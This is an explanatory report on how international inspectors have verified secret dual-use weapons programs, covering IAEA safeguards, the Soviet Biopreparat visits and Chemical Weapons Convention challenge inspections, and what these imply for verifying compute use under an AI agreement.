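# Verifying Secret Dual-Use Industrial Programs by International Inspection, and What It Implies for AI Training

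## What can an inspection be asked to show about a secret program?

International inspection checks whether a state is keeping a promise not to build certain weapons. Under an arms-control treaty or a United Nations Security Council resolution, an outside body sends inspectors to factories, laboratories and storage sites to measure equipment, take samples, read records and question workers. In the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Syria, inspectors had to work out what a government had done in secret, often inside what looked like ordinary industry. Researchers now ask whether similar methods could check compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

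Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning that it serves permitted civilian work and prohibited work equally well. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, points out that fermenters worldwide make medicines, dairy products, alcoholic drinks and biofuels, and that the same equipment could produce biological warfare agents. Such plants have few outward features that a satellite could detect, and Smithson judges that peaceful and military work are barely easier to tell apart from inside. Gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can likewise supply a power reactor or a bomb, and a building full of AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a prohibited model the next.

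Secrecy is also weak evidence of a violation. Vaccine makers hide their processes from competitors, and armies hide lawful defenses from enemies, so inspectors who are denied access to a site learn very little about what is inside.

### Four separate claims

Inspectors asked to "verify" a program may have to determine whether a facility exists, what it can do, what its owner has used it for, or whether the state has any others like it. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

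Inspectors can most easily confirm that a secret facility exists, because they only have to visit it, provided that somebody knows where to look. For example, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002, after which inspectors went in and found violations.

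Inspectors judge what a facility can do by comparing the building with its drawings, examining the equipment and calculating the most it could produce. With dual-use equipment, that maximum may be the same whether the owner has broken the treaty for years or has always complied.

Use is harder to show because it mostly happens when no inspector is there. Samples may carry traces of earlier work, and production logs, purchase records and workers' accounts can help fill in the rest, but an owner with enough warning can clean rooms and burn files. In 2025 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear industry, reported the agency's conclusion that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear program that ended some twenty years earlier, in the early 2000s. The IAEA also reported that Iran's attempts to sanitize the locations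 had impeded verification.

Showing that a country has no other facility is much harder, because the claim covers the whole country and inspectors can visit only a few places. Clean visits cannot prove the claim, however many there are, though a single discovery would disprove it. A clean result is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to find a hidden facility if one existed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its governing Board in 1991 that inspectors could not search a state's territory blindly and needed outside information about where to look.

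The IAEA's safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the agency describes the assurance it offers as "credible" and states that it is not absolute. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It reaches this conclusion when a full evaluation has found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at known plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. The conclusion is an inference from the absence of such indications, so it can be only as strong as the search for them.

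### Declarations and the evidence for them

Inspection normally begins with a declaration, in which a state reports its facilities and materials. The sites it reports are called declared sites, and any others are undeclared. Inspectors then test whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state reported is true, and complete, meaning that it reported everything it should have. If a state reports three plants and understates the output of one, its declaration is incorrect. If it also has a fourth plant, the declaration is incomplete, and even perfect measurements at the three declared plants may never reveal the fourth.

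A declaration's correctness is easier to verify than its completeness, but inspectors still need access. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had written to Iran in January 2026 to say that, without declarations, status reports and the access to verify them, it could not conclude that Iran had kept even its declared material in peaceful use.

The evidence comes from several sources, each with a characteristic weakness.

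| Evidence | What it bears on best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Existence and capability of a known site | Inspectors see one place on one day |
| Samples | Past use, where the work leaves physical traces | Cleaning can remove traces, and permitted work may explain them |
| Records | Quantities and past use | The inspected party usually wrote them |
| Interviews | Purpose, past use, hints of other sites | Workers may be afraid, or may know only their own part |
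| Remote monitoring by cameras, seals and sensors | Use between visits | It covers only the places where inspectors installed it |
| National technical means: a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence | Existence of undeclared sites | The state that owns the intelligence chooses what to share |

The IAEA uses these in combination. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the agency's information into what the state provides, what the agency collects through its own safeguards work, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. One database gathers open material twice a day, and analysts check each entry by hand. The paper attributes the system's strength to cross-checking, because to go unnoticed, a false declaration has to agree with both the agency's own measurements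 and information the state does not control. But most of the measurements come from places the inspectors already know, so leads on unknown sites tend to come from outside sources.

### What three treaties allow inspectors to do

The rights of inspectors differ sharply between the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, although all three deal with dual-use technology.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visit regularly, measure the material and compare the results with the state's accounts. The agency cannot punish a state, but its Board can report one to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have only voluntary agreements, under which each state lists facilities and the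 IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out routine inspections, oversees the destruction of declared stockpiles and investigates alleged violations. A member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused state may not refuse the inspection, but it may invoke managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. On paper, this is the most direct provision in any of the three treaties for dealing with undeclared sites.

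The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal inspection process. Members consult one another and share information voluntarily. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information. Many governments also hold that biological compliance is impossible to monitor, for the equipment-related reasons given above. Smithson disputes this, pointing out that after the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered a weapons program among Iraq's dual-use biological plants despite great efforts to hide it. Her example shows that biological inspection can work, but the Security Council had forced a defeated Iraq to accept inspectors with powers that no peacetime treaty comes close to granting.

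### How nuclear safeguards missed undeclared sites

For their first twenty years, the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. Inspectors looked for undeclared production inside the facilities they visited, especially research reactors, but not for facilities that nobody had reported. This gap became clear in 1991, when the agency learned that Iraq had pursued a clandestine weapons program while under safeguards.

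The practice was more at fault than the legal text. The standard agreement already covered "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what the state reported. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's Board asked the agency to verify that declarations were both correct and complete, and reaffirmed the agency's right to do so (IAEA 2013). The Board also made states report new plants earlier. Until 1992, a state had to supply preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered the building. Under the new rule, it had to do so as soon as it decided to build.

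Inspectors' tools were still limited. An inspector who suspected an unreported site could ask for a "special inspection", but this was exceptional and confrontational. When the agency sought access to two such sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea did not grant it, and the Board could only report the matter to the Security Council.

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, was meant to make such access ordinary. A state that accepts the protocol gives the agency an expanded declaration covering every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines onward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the declaration includes trade in specified nuclear equipment and the state's general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may then ask to enter a location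 to check for undeclared material or activity, or to settle a question about the declaration. A hidden program therefore has to be consistent with more information. For example, a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and equipment, and the protocol lets the agency see more of both. The State Department's analysis of the American version, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, gives deterrence as another purpose, since a government that expects early detection may decide not to start.

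*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol applies, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but it would not include undetected violations, and because the protocol is voluntary, the states with the most to hide could stay out.

The IAEA (2025) reported that 144 states had a protocol in force by the middle of 2025, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement. Even for those 138, the agency often does not make a finding on completeness. The Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad (2026), citing the agency's annual statement, reported that 75 of them received the broader conclusion for 2025. For the other 63, the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared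 existed. It made the same limited finding for 32 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

### AI programs, public and private

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage in the materials they track. Baker observes that uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and that obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. The nearest counterpart in AI is computing hardware.

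A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The largest runs use thousands of AI chips, processors built to do the arithmetic of such models very fast and in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. Suppose that 10,000 of them work for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of that speed:

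10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Half as many chips would take twice as long to do the same computation, so inspectors who count a site's chips can calculate the most computation it could have done in a given time. The count shows the site's capability, but not whether the owner used the chips to train a model or to serve customers.

Krawec proposes an AI version of the IAEA's inventory listing, the itemized account of all nuclear material at a facility. Developers or data-center operators would report their hardware in confidence to a central authority. She considers the idea sound but hard to implement soon, because no body has the power to demand such reports.

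The obstacles to an inspection depend on who keeps the secret as well as what it is. A state that classifies an AI program as a security secret can make disclosure a crime. It also controls inspectors' entry to the country and writes the declaration they check, so if it leaves the program out, it does so knowingly. A company protects a trade secret because the information loses its value once competitors have it. Its government can legally require it to admit inspectors, and a credible promise of confidentiality may address much of its objection.

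Arms-control treaties bind states, but a government may not know what every private company on its territory is computing. It could therefore sign an incomplete declaration in good faith. Inspectors who found the omission would still have to establish whether the government had lied or had never been told.

Neither civilian nor military secrecy has always prevented inspection. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The distinction between civilian and military work can also be false from the start, as it was at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet enterprise that made medicines and veterinary products and served as cover for a biological weapons program.

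## What did visits to Soviet biological plants confirm?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and created Biopreparat a year later. According to Smithson, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers founded it by joint decree to give a new weapons program a civilian industrial front. Biopreparat ran just under 40 facilities, which reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. About 30,000 of its staff worked on weapons, nearly half of the program's roughly 65,000 people. The Ministry of Defense funded the weapons work through its 15th Directorate, which also supplied most of the staff and coordinated Biopreparat's work with that of about a dozen military institutes.

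The plants' civilian cover was partly true, since many of them made medicines and veterinary products for the Soviet market and for export. Lecture slides from CISSM, a center for security studies at the University of Maryland, put the civilian share of the work at 15 percent and describe two prepared cover stories, or "legends". The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, and the "closed legend" was that it researched defenses against germ weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. An inspector who saw through the first story would then be told the second.

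Christopher Davis, a British defense intelligence officer, described another advantage of a civilian front in an interview with the American television program Frontline, *Dr. Christopher Davis*. Foreign governments can identify military sites fairly easily, but a civilian plant attracts less notice, and its managers can refuse inspectors access to a room by claiming that the work inside is a commercial secret. The Soviet Union also kept some plants, including those at Berdsk and Omutninsk, in reserve for wartime production. Inspectors visiting a reserve plant in peacetime might see no prohibited work because none was under way.

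### The first visits, January 1991

Western governments had suspected a Soviet program since at least 1979, when anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat facilities.

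David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed, in both directions. VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification, published his account as a chapter in its *Verification Yearbook 2002*. The teams' reports remain classified, so outsiders depend heavily on what Kelly and a few other participants chose to disclose.

Soviet officials had years to prepare. Kanatjan Alibekov, then a senior Biopreparat manager, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that in about 1986 or 1987 the government asked whether it could open some facilities without revealing their purpose. Many scientists and managers thought it impossible. By then, Soviet leaders expected on-site visits under the chemical weapons treaty, which was still being negotiated. The CISSM slides date a Politburo timetable for destroying stockpiles and weapon-filling lines to the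 same period. If that is right, the prospect of inspection helped to eliminate both weapons and evidence of them.

Bargaining over the terms gave the hosts still more time. The two sides had to agree on the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site, recording, vaccinations and the size of the team. Frank Malinoski, an American army medical researcher on the team, recalled in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that Soviet officials stonewalled the visitors in London for two weeks in December 1990. The terms also specified which sites the team would see, so the hosts knew which ones to clean.

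A dozen inspectors finally visited four institutes in January 1991, spending about two days at each. The two governments had picked institutes that Pasechnik knew well. The Soviet hosts allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. According to Kelly, the team could not work with documents and had to argue over sampling. The inspectors therefore had to rely on what they could see and what people would tell them.

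At the Institute of Microbiology in Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, where scientists study how germs behave in air. After an argument, the inspectors got into one steel chamber. The light was not working, and when Davis took a small flashlight from a colleague, a Soviet official seized his hand and held on for some minutes. Davis found the chamber pitted inside and the inner face of its door badly dented, which he took as a sign of explosive tests. His hosts said the door had fitted poorly and workmen had hammered it.

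The dispute at Koltsovo, in Siberia, was about smallpox virus, which only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold under World Health Organization arrangements. According to Kelly, technical staff at the Koltsovo Institute of Molecular Biology admitted that they were researching the virus, and senior officials then contradicted them. Davis remembered his group waiting in a room for an hour or more while the hosts telephoned for instructions. He also saw a system for modeling how aerosols drift over towns. The hosts said it was for pollution research, and he conceded that it could be. The smallpox admission was harder to explain away because it showed a breach of the health organization's rules, although research on a virus does not by itself prove that a weapon exists.

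In Leningrad the team visited the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, where Pasechnik had worked. The hosts said its explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and its sealed grinding machines were for grinding salt. Grinding salt does not require sealed machines, so the mismatch counted against the hosts. The team also visited the Institute of Immunology at Chekhov. Davis recalled that an immunology institute, apparently this one, had weapons on its guardroom wall.

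Much of what the inspectors noticed was missing equipment. Malinoski walked into a cold room two stories high and about 40 feet square, found it empty, and got only vague answers about what it had held. Elsewhere he saw rows of fermenters a story and a half tall. His hosts told him that all of it was for defensive research and that they normally used large fermenters. He compared this with the American defensive program, which used only two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, while one building at Obolensk had eight double-height stories, with three floors for plague alone. He concluded that a defensive program did not need so much capacity.

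The team came home convinced that the Soviet Union had an active weapons program and that the civilian institutes were part of it. Yet when the interviewer asked Malinoski for proof, he first cited earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's testimony. Kelly likewise writes that the visits confirmed intelligence assessments without producing a "smoking gun". The inspectors had expected to find a program, which may have led them to read too much into signs such as an empty room.

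Russia later provided a check on the team's judgment. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, his officials sent the United Nations a declaration about it. The Spectator (1993) reported that the declaration listed Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo among the sites of offensive research. These were three of the four places the team had visited.

### Soviet inspectors in the United States

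Gorbachev's invitation came without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits to Western sites. Kelly thinks it was a mistake to agree to this. The Americans and British wanted something close to a challenge inspection, in which only the suspected party is inspected, and reciprocity let Moscow shift attention to the Western sites. He grants that reciprocity also kept the process going.

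In December 1991 a Soviet team visited Fort Detrick, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, a laboratory at the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania. At Pine Bluff the visitors saw derelict filling lines and dilapidated bunkers, and at Fort Detrick partly dismantled test chambers, all left over from the offensive program the United States had given up in 1969. The open-air test grids at Dugway still worked, which Kelly attributes to defensive preparations for the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet side claimed that the Americans had only mothballed their capability.

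The claim had some basis in the list of equipment, since Fort Detrick could still produce agents on a small scale, but the condition of the buildings was evidence against it. Alibekov, who was on the Soviet team, had firmly believed in a secret American program until he saw that everything was abandoned. He says he reported that no program existed. He also says that the general in charge of the 15th Directorate had told subordinates on the team that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of one. Alibekov defected to the United States in 1992, so he had reasons to tell the story this way, but Davis also thought that some of the Soviet team went home persuaded that there was no program. Even a convincing visit may not change an official conclusion when the inspectors' superiors have already decided what the report should say.

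### The rights promised in September 1992

Yeltsin outlawed the program by decree in April 1992. In August, after another defector reported continuing violations, the American and British governments protested again, and in September the three governments issued a joint statement from Moscow, reproduced in full in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled its experimental production lines and closed its test facility. It also reported halving the staff of its military biological programs and cutting their research funding by 30 percent.

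Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". The January 1991 team had been allowed almost none of this. Visitors had to respect proprietary information, under principles the parties had not yet agreed on, and the Americans and British had to open comparable sites of their own after the initial visits to Russia.

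The statement lists the same rights for military sites but does not commit the governments to granting them. They agreed only to set up working groups to "address" such visits, on a reciprocal basis and with protection for confidential information. The CISSM slides summarize the statement as a promise of access to Defense Ministry sites, which goes further than the wording.

The working groups were also supposed to examine whether any plant had equipment or spare capacity that did not fit its stated purpose. Such a study could have given the three countries a shared standard for judging dual-use plants, but it never took place. Kelly writes that, of the ideas in the statement, only the visits to non-military sites went ahead. A British minister later told Parliament that a single working group had met twice.

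The promised access also shrank in May 1993, when the parties agreed on rules to protect proprietary information. Hosts now had to brief visitors and provide staff authorized to discuss past work, but the rules limited sampling and recording and introduced managed access. This was eight months after the joint statement and before the main round of visits began.

### The second round in Russia

The first event under the statement was a Russian inquiry in November 1992. A commission of senior academics, appointed on Yeltsin's orders, examined the Leningrad institute with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the commission watched. The commission concluded that the institute was not doing anything improper at the time. The observers left frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the work they saw continuing.

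In October 1993 a joint team went to a veterinary virology institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk. In January 1994 a team visited another chemical plant, at Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. The agreed notice was 24 hours, but for practical reasons the visitors often gave it on a Friday for the following Monday. Kelly found the sites clearly prepared, as they were government facilities.

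The hardest argument was over the meaning of "site". The agreement allowed the team to visit only four, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations of concern. A legal definition prevailed over one based on geography or function, so the inspectors could not fully explore neighboring buildings. Russian officials would open a neighboring site only if the team gave up another on its list. At Pokrov, they denied any connection with an associated research institute.

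Even so, Kelly reports that the teams consistently found large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. Containment, the sealed rooms and other barriers that keep germs from escaping, was also stricter than the current work required. Containment is expensive, and a plant with harmless products has little reason to pay for it. Kelly took these features as evidence of biological activity since 1975, when the convention entered into force.

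On the second visit to Obolensk, the team looked mainly for change. Kelly credits the process with the destruction of some equipment there, and he notes that Berdsk and Omutninsk changed their use. He cannot say how much of this was due to the inspectors, because the Russian economy was collapsing and institutes needed civilian work to survive.

### Russian inspectors at Pfizer and Evans Medical

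The Russians then used their right to make comparable visits. In February 1994 they inspected two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, in Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, as well as the US government's animal disease center on Plum Island, New York. In March they visited Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool.

Vigo had been a weapons plant, and the Russian team could still see the large fermenters and filling lines that the United States had built there by the end of the Second World War. All of it dated from the 1940s and had long since fallen into disrepair, which supported the American account. At Evans Medical, a British company, the Russians suspected anthrax production. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped it handle the visit, and Kelly,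 himself a British official, judges that the company comfortably showed it had never done prohibited work.

Pfizer resisted until Vice President Al Gore intervened in person. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's business, but news of them alarmed the whole American drug industry. He considers the industry's reaction one reason the United States decided in 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the convention.

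Seachrist, writing for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that the companies opposed even a "clarification visit", in which inspectors would follow up a question about a declaration. They argued that a visit would bring the bad press of an accusation and might let a knowledgeable inspector learn valuable secrets. This is a partisan argument from companies with money at stake, but the risk was real. Representative Christopher Shays, opening a hearing in September 2000, noted that a single microscopic organism could contain the blueprint for a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), also records that the drug makers' association had declined to testify.

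Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, gave the hearing some evidence on the other side. Her department's sites had by then been through 270 on-site activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and as far as the department knew, none had disclosed anything sensitive. But military depots differ from drug laboratories, and the 270 included long rotations of monitors at destruction plants. The government also had its own secrets to protect, and Koch wanted to keep any biological protocol from exposing gaps in American defenses against germ weapons.

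Russian officials blame the Americans for what followed. *Bio research transfer to third countries*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives the account of Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection force. He said that Pfizer companies were inspected on 48 hours' notice, that the drug makers reacted very badly, and that Washington then used business secrets as a pretext to block all further verification. Kelly's account agrees on the notice period and the reaction. But Kirillov's version is partisan too, and in the remarks TASS reported, he did not mention the Russian military sites that the Americans and British had been trying to visit.

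### The dispute over military sites

Those sites mattered more than any the teams had seen. Kelly describes Biopreparat as peripheral to the program, a source of expertise and respectability. According to Alibekov, the finished weapons had been stored at Defense Ministry facilities. Zilinskas lists four major such facilities for the 1980s: institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

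Russian negotiators would not open any military site until the three governments had agreed on definitions and procedures, which they called "rules of the road". According to the CISSM slides, they complained that the lack of such rules on earlier visits had led the Americans and British to make false accusations. A government can reasonably want rules before foreigners enter its military laboratories, but the accusations were hardly false, since Russia had admitted to the program in 1992. The rules under discussion would also have kept the restrictions that had hampered the earlier teams, with a two-day limit, a narrow definition of a site and objectives that both sides had to approve beforehand.

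At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their past programs, but Russia gave none. Russia's presentation in Moscow that autumn fell well short of what the others expected. David Franz, an American colonel at the Moscow talks, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the negotiators haggled over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. His chief sent him and a Russian colonel into another room to work on a disputed passage because it was "only science". The two scientists settled it in about twenty minutes and returned to find the diplomats still arguing over arrangements.

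The demands kept growing. Russia asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and in 1995 the parties added sites that had been active before 1975. They found no way to get access to relevant sites in countries outside the agreement, such as other former Soviet republics. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and, according to Kelly, got no answer. Kelly blames the failure on a shared lack of resolve, at a time when Western governments had other issues with Russia that looked easier to settle.

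### How much the physical signs could prove

At a dual-use plant, inspectors have to ask how well each sign fits the stated purpose, and whether the host has a believable explanation.

| Sign | Example | Explanation given or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Fermenters a story and a half tall | "Just the way they did things" |
| High containment | Barriers stricter than current work needed | Earlier lawful work with dangerous germs |
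| Test chambers | Dented steel door at Obolensk | A workman's hammer; defensive research |
| Missing equipment | Empty two-story cold room | Repairs, or a change of product |
| Mismatch with the product | Sealed machines for grinding salt | Little that is believable |
| Age and condition | Ruined 1940s equipment at Vigo | Supported the host's account |

A sign is strong evidence if it is common at weapons plants and rare at innocent ones. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of those two frequencies. Suppose, for illustration, that excessive containment is four times as common at weapons plants as at innocent ones. If inspectors already think a plant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, the sign raises the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 4:1. If they picked the plant at random and the odds were 1:20, the sign raises them only to 1:5, and the plant is still probably innocent.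 The inspectors of 1991 started from high odds because they had Pasechnik's testimony. A team that saw the same rooms without a defector's testimony would have had good reason to be less sure.

Inspectors also cannot multiply the ratios for several signs together, because the signs may share one innocent cause. A plant might be large, heavily sealed and half empty because it once did lawful work on dangerous diseases and then closed.

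The visits were most convincing about the plants' production capability. Inspectors saw the buildings and fermenters, and by Malinoski's account the hosts freely agreed that they could produce large quantities. The inspectors and hosts disagreed about why the hosts wanted to produce that much.

The visits provided weaker evidence of the program's purpose. Signs of explosive testing and sealed machinery were hard to reconcile with ordinary industry, but the hosts could still claim the work was defensive, and even a real defensive program needs some test chambers. Malinoski's best answer was the scale of the work, an argument that depends on a comparison with American practice. Inspectors also could not tell from a chamber when it was last used. Yeltsin's admission did more to settle the program's purpose than anything the inspectors saw. The visits could provide even less evidence about the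 future, since Alibekov estimated that Russia could resume production within two to three months of deciding to do so.

The teams had only indirect evidence about the sites that stayed closed. Pasechnik's accounts of the places they visited had proved accurate, and Kelly writes that this gave them confidence in what he had said about others. But Pasechnik had worked on the civilian side, so his record was less of a guide to the military institutes. In 2002 Kelly wrote that the military part of the program was still concealed, and that no inspection procedure so far devised was likely to determine whether Russia had given up biological weapons permanently.

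## How far can a host limit inspectors' access?

Inspectors visiting Soviet and Russian plants repeatedly argued with their hosts about cameras, samples and boundaries. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled most of these points in advance through its rules for challenge inspections of suspected sites and for managed access (the limits a host may set). The details are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

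### From the request to the gate

A state first sends a request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its Executive Council of 41 member governments. The request gives the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information supporting it. It also names an observer from the requesting state.

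The Council can stop an inspection that it finds frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, considers such a vote extremely unlikely. Thirty-one governments would have to vote against the inspection, and any absence would in effect count as a vote for it.

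The Director-General must tell the host where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The host and the team must then try to agree on a perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state has already proposed one, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building. A host that accepts this line must bring the team to it within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. A host that objects has 24 hours to propose another line, which must enclose the whole requested area, and has the same 36-hour deadline to deliver the team. The two sides may negotiate at the site for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's line becomes final.

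Another rule requires the host to let the team inside the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after its arrival in the country, which is the sum of those two periods. Adding the minimum notice gives the full delay:

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

A host that waits until each deadline therefore has five days between learning which site is under suspicion and opening it. It may have longer, because 12 hours is the treaty's minimum notice. Most declared sites have much shorter deadlines.

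| Stage | Undeclared site | Declared weapons or industrial site |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team arrives in the country | At least 12 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Arrival to perimeter | Up to 36 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Perimeter to entry | Up to 72 hours | Up to 3 hours |
| Total with the shortest notice | 120 hours | 39 hours |

For laboratories and test sites that a state has declared as part of a past weapons program, the wait at the perimeter may last 12 hours, bringing the total to 48 hours.

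A host thus has about three times as long to provide access to an undeclared site as to a declared one. According to Tucker, a government may legitimately need time to find out who owns the site, obtain a usable map and secure unrelated secrets. But a guilty government can use the same days to remove evidence. The annex calls for access "as soon as possible", and the experts at the workshop recorded a dispute about what that means. The US Defense Department thought the host had an absolute right to the 108 hours, and others disagreed.

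The annex has rules meant to limit what can leave the site in the meantime. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Tucker reports that the OPCW gave a host's own log no credibility. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep the log themselves and may examine departing vehicles, though they may not search people or private cars. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left together at a shift change, so the team concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Exit monitoring might stop a host from removing bulky equipment or tons of chemicals, but it offers little protection against the removal of documents.

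Inspectors waiting at the perimeter are still allowed to use monitoring instruments and take air, soil, wipe and wastewater samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside it. This gives a host a reason to propose a wider perimeter, which keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings and leaves them more ground to search.

Under U.S. law, the government must also obtain a criminal warrant if the owner of a private site refuses entry, and it needs a separate warrant for each owner who refuses. According to Tucker, most other countries have passed laws that make a warrant unnecessary.

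### What the host may cover

Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them on the site's layout and safety and may point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. Under the annex, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

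The host may also insist on random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, and see only those. If only one of a site's 20 similar buildings holds evidence and inspectors pick five at random, they have a 25 percent chance of including it. Good intelligence about which building matters would help inspectors more than several extra picks.

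The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists or the substances those chemicals break down into. To enforce this, the OPCW's instruments run "blinding" software, which withholds part of the result. It has five settings, each hiding more than the last. Tucker's workshop concluded that blinding seriously reduced the value of sampling. Hiding an unlisted chemical can protect a company's most valuable secret, but that chemical might also be the clue inspectors need.

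Time also limits sampling. The inspection can last at most 84 hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to extend it. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyze only about five to seven samples on site. Samples taken at least 48 hours before the end should give results before the team leaves, so inspectors have to choose nearly all of them in the first 36 hours, when they know least about the site.

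In return for these protections, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may protect national security, but may not use any of these provisions to conceal a violation. Where it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show the inspectors by other means that the covered object or closed room is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

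How convincing such a demonstration is depends on what the inspectors are looking for. By glancing through a door, they can rule out a large production vessel, but they learn almost nothing about the contents of a filing cabinet or a computer. Tucker noted in 2002 that the OPCW recruited no specialists in forensic computing and that a host could restrict access to electronic records in any case. The problem is worse in an AI data center, where the files inspectors need as evidence may also be the trade secrets the host wants to protect. Researchers have proposed technical ways around this problem.

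The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave and how far this allowed them to do their job. A host that hides too much from them can therefore fail to get a clean report even if they don't find it guilty.

### Lessons from trial inspections

At least eight countries had rehearsed challenge inspections on their own territory by 2002, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Britain and the United States. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop what Britain had learned from trials at government facilities, some of them sensitive. He concluded that a host that prepares carefully can give inspectors some form of access to any building, however secret.

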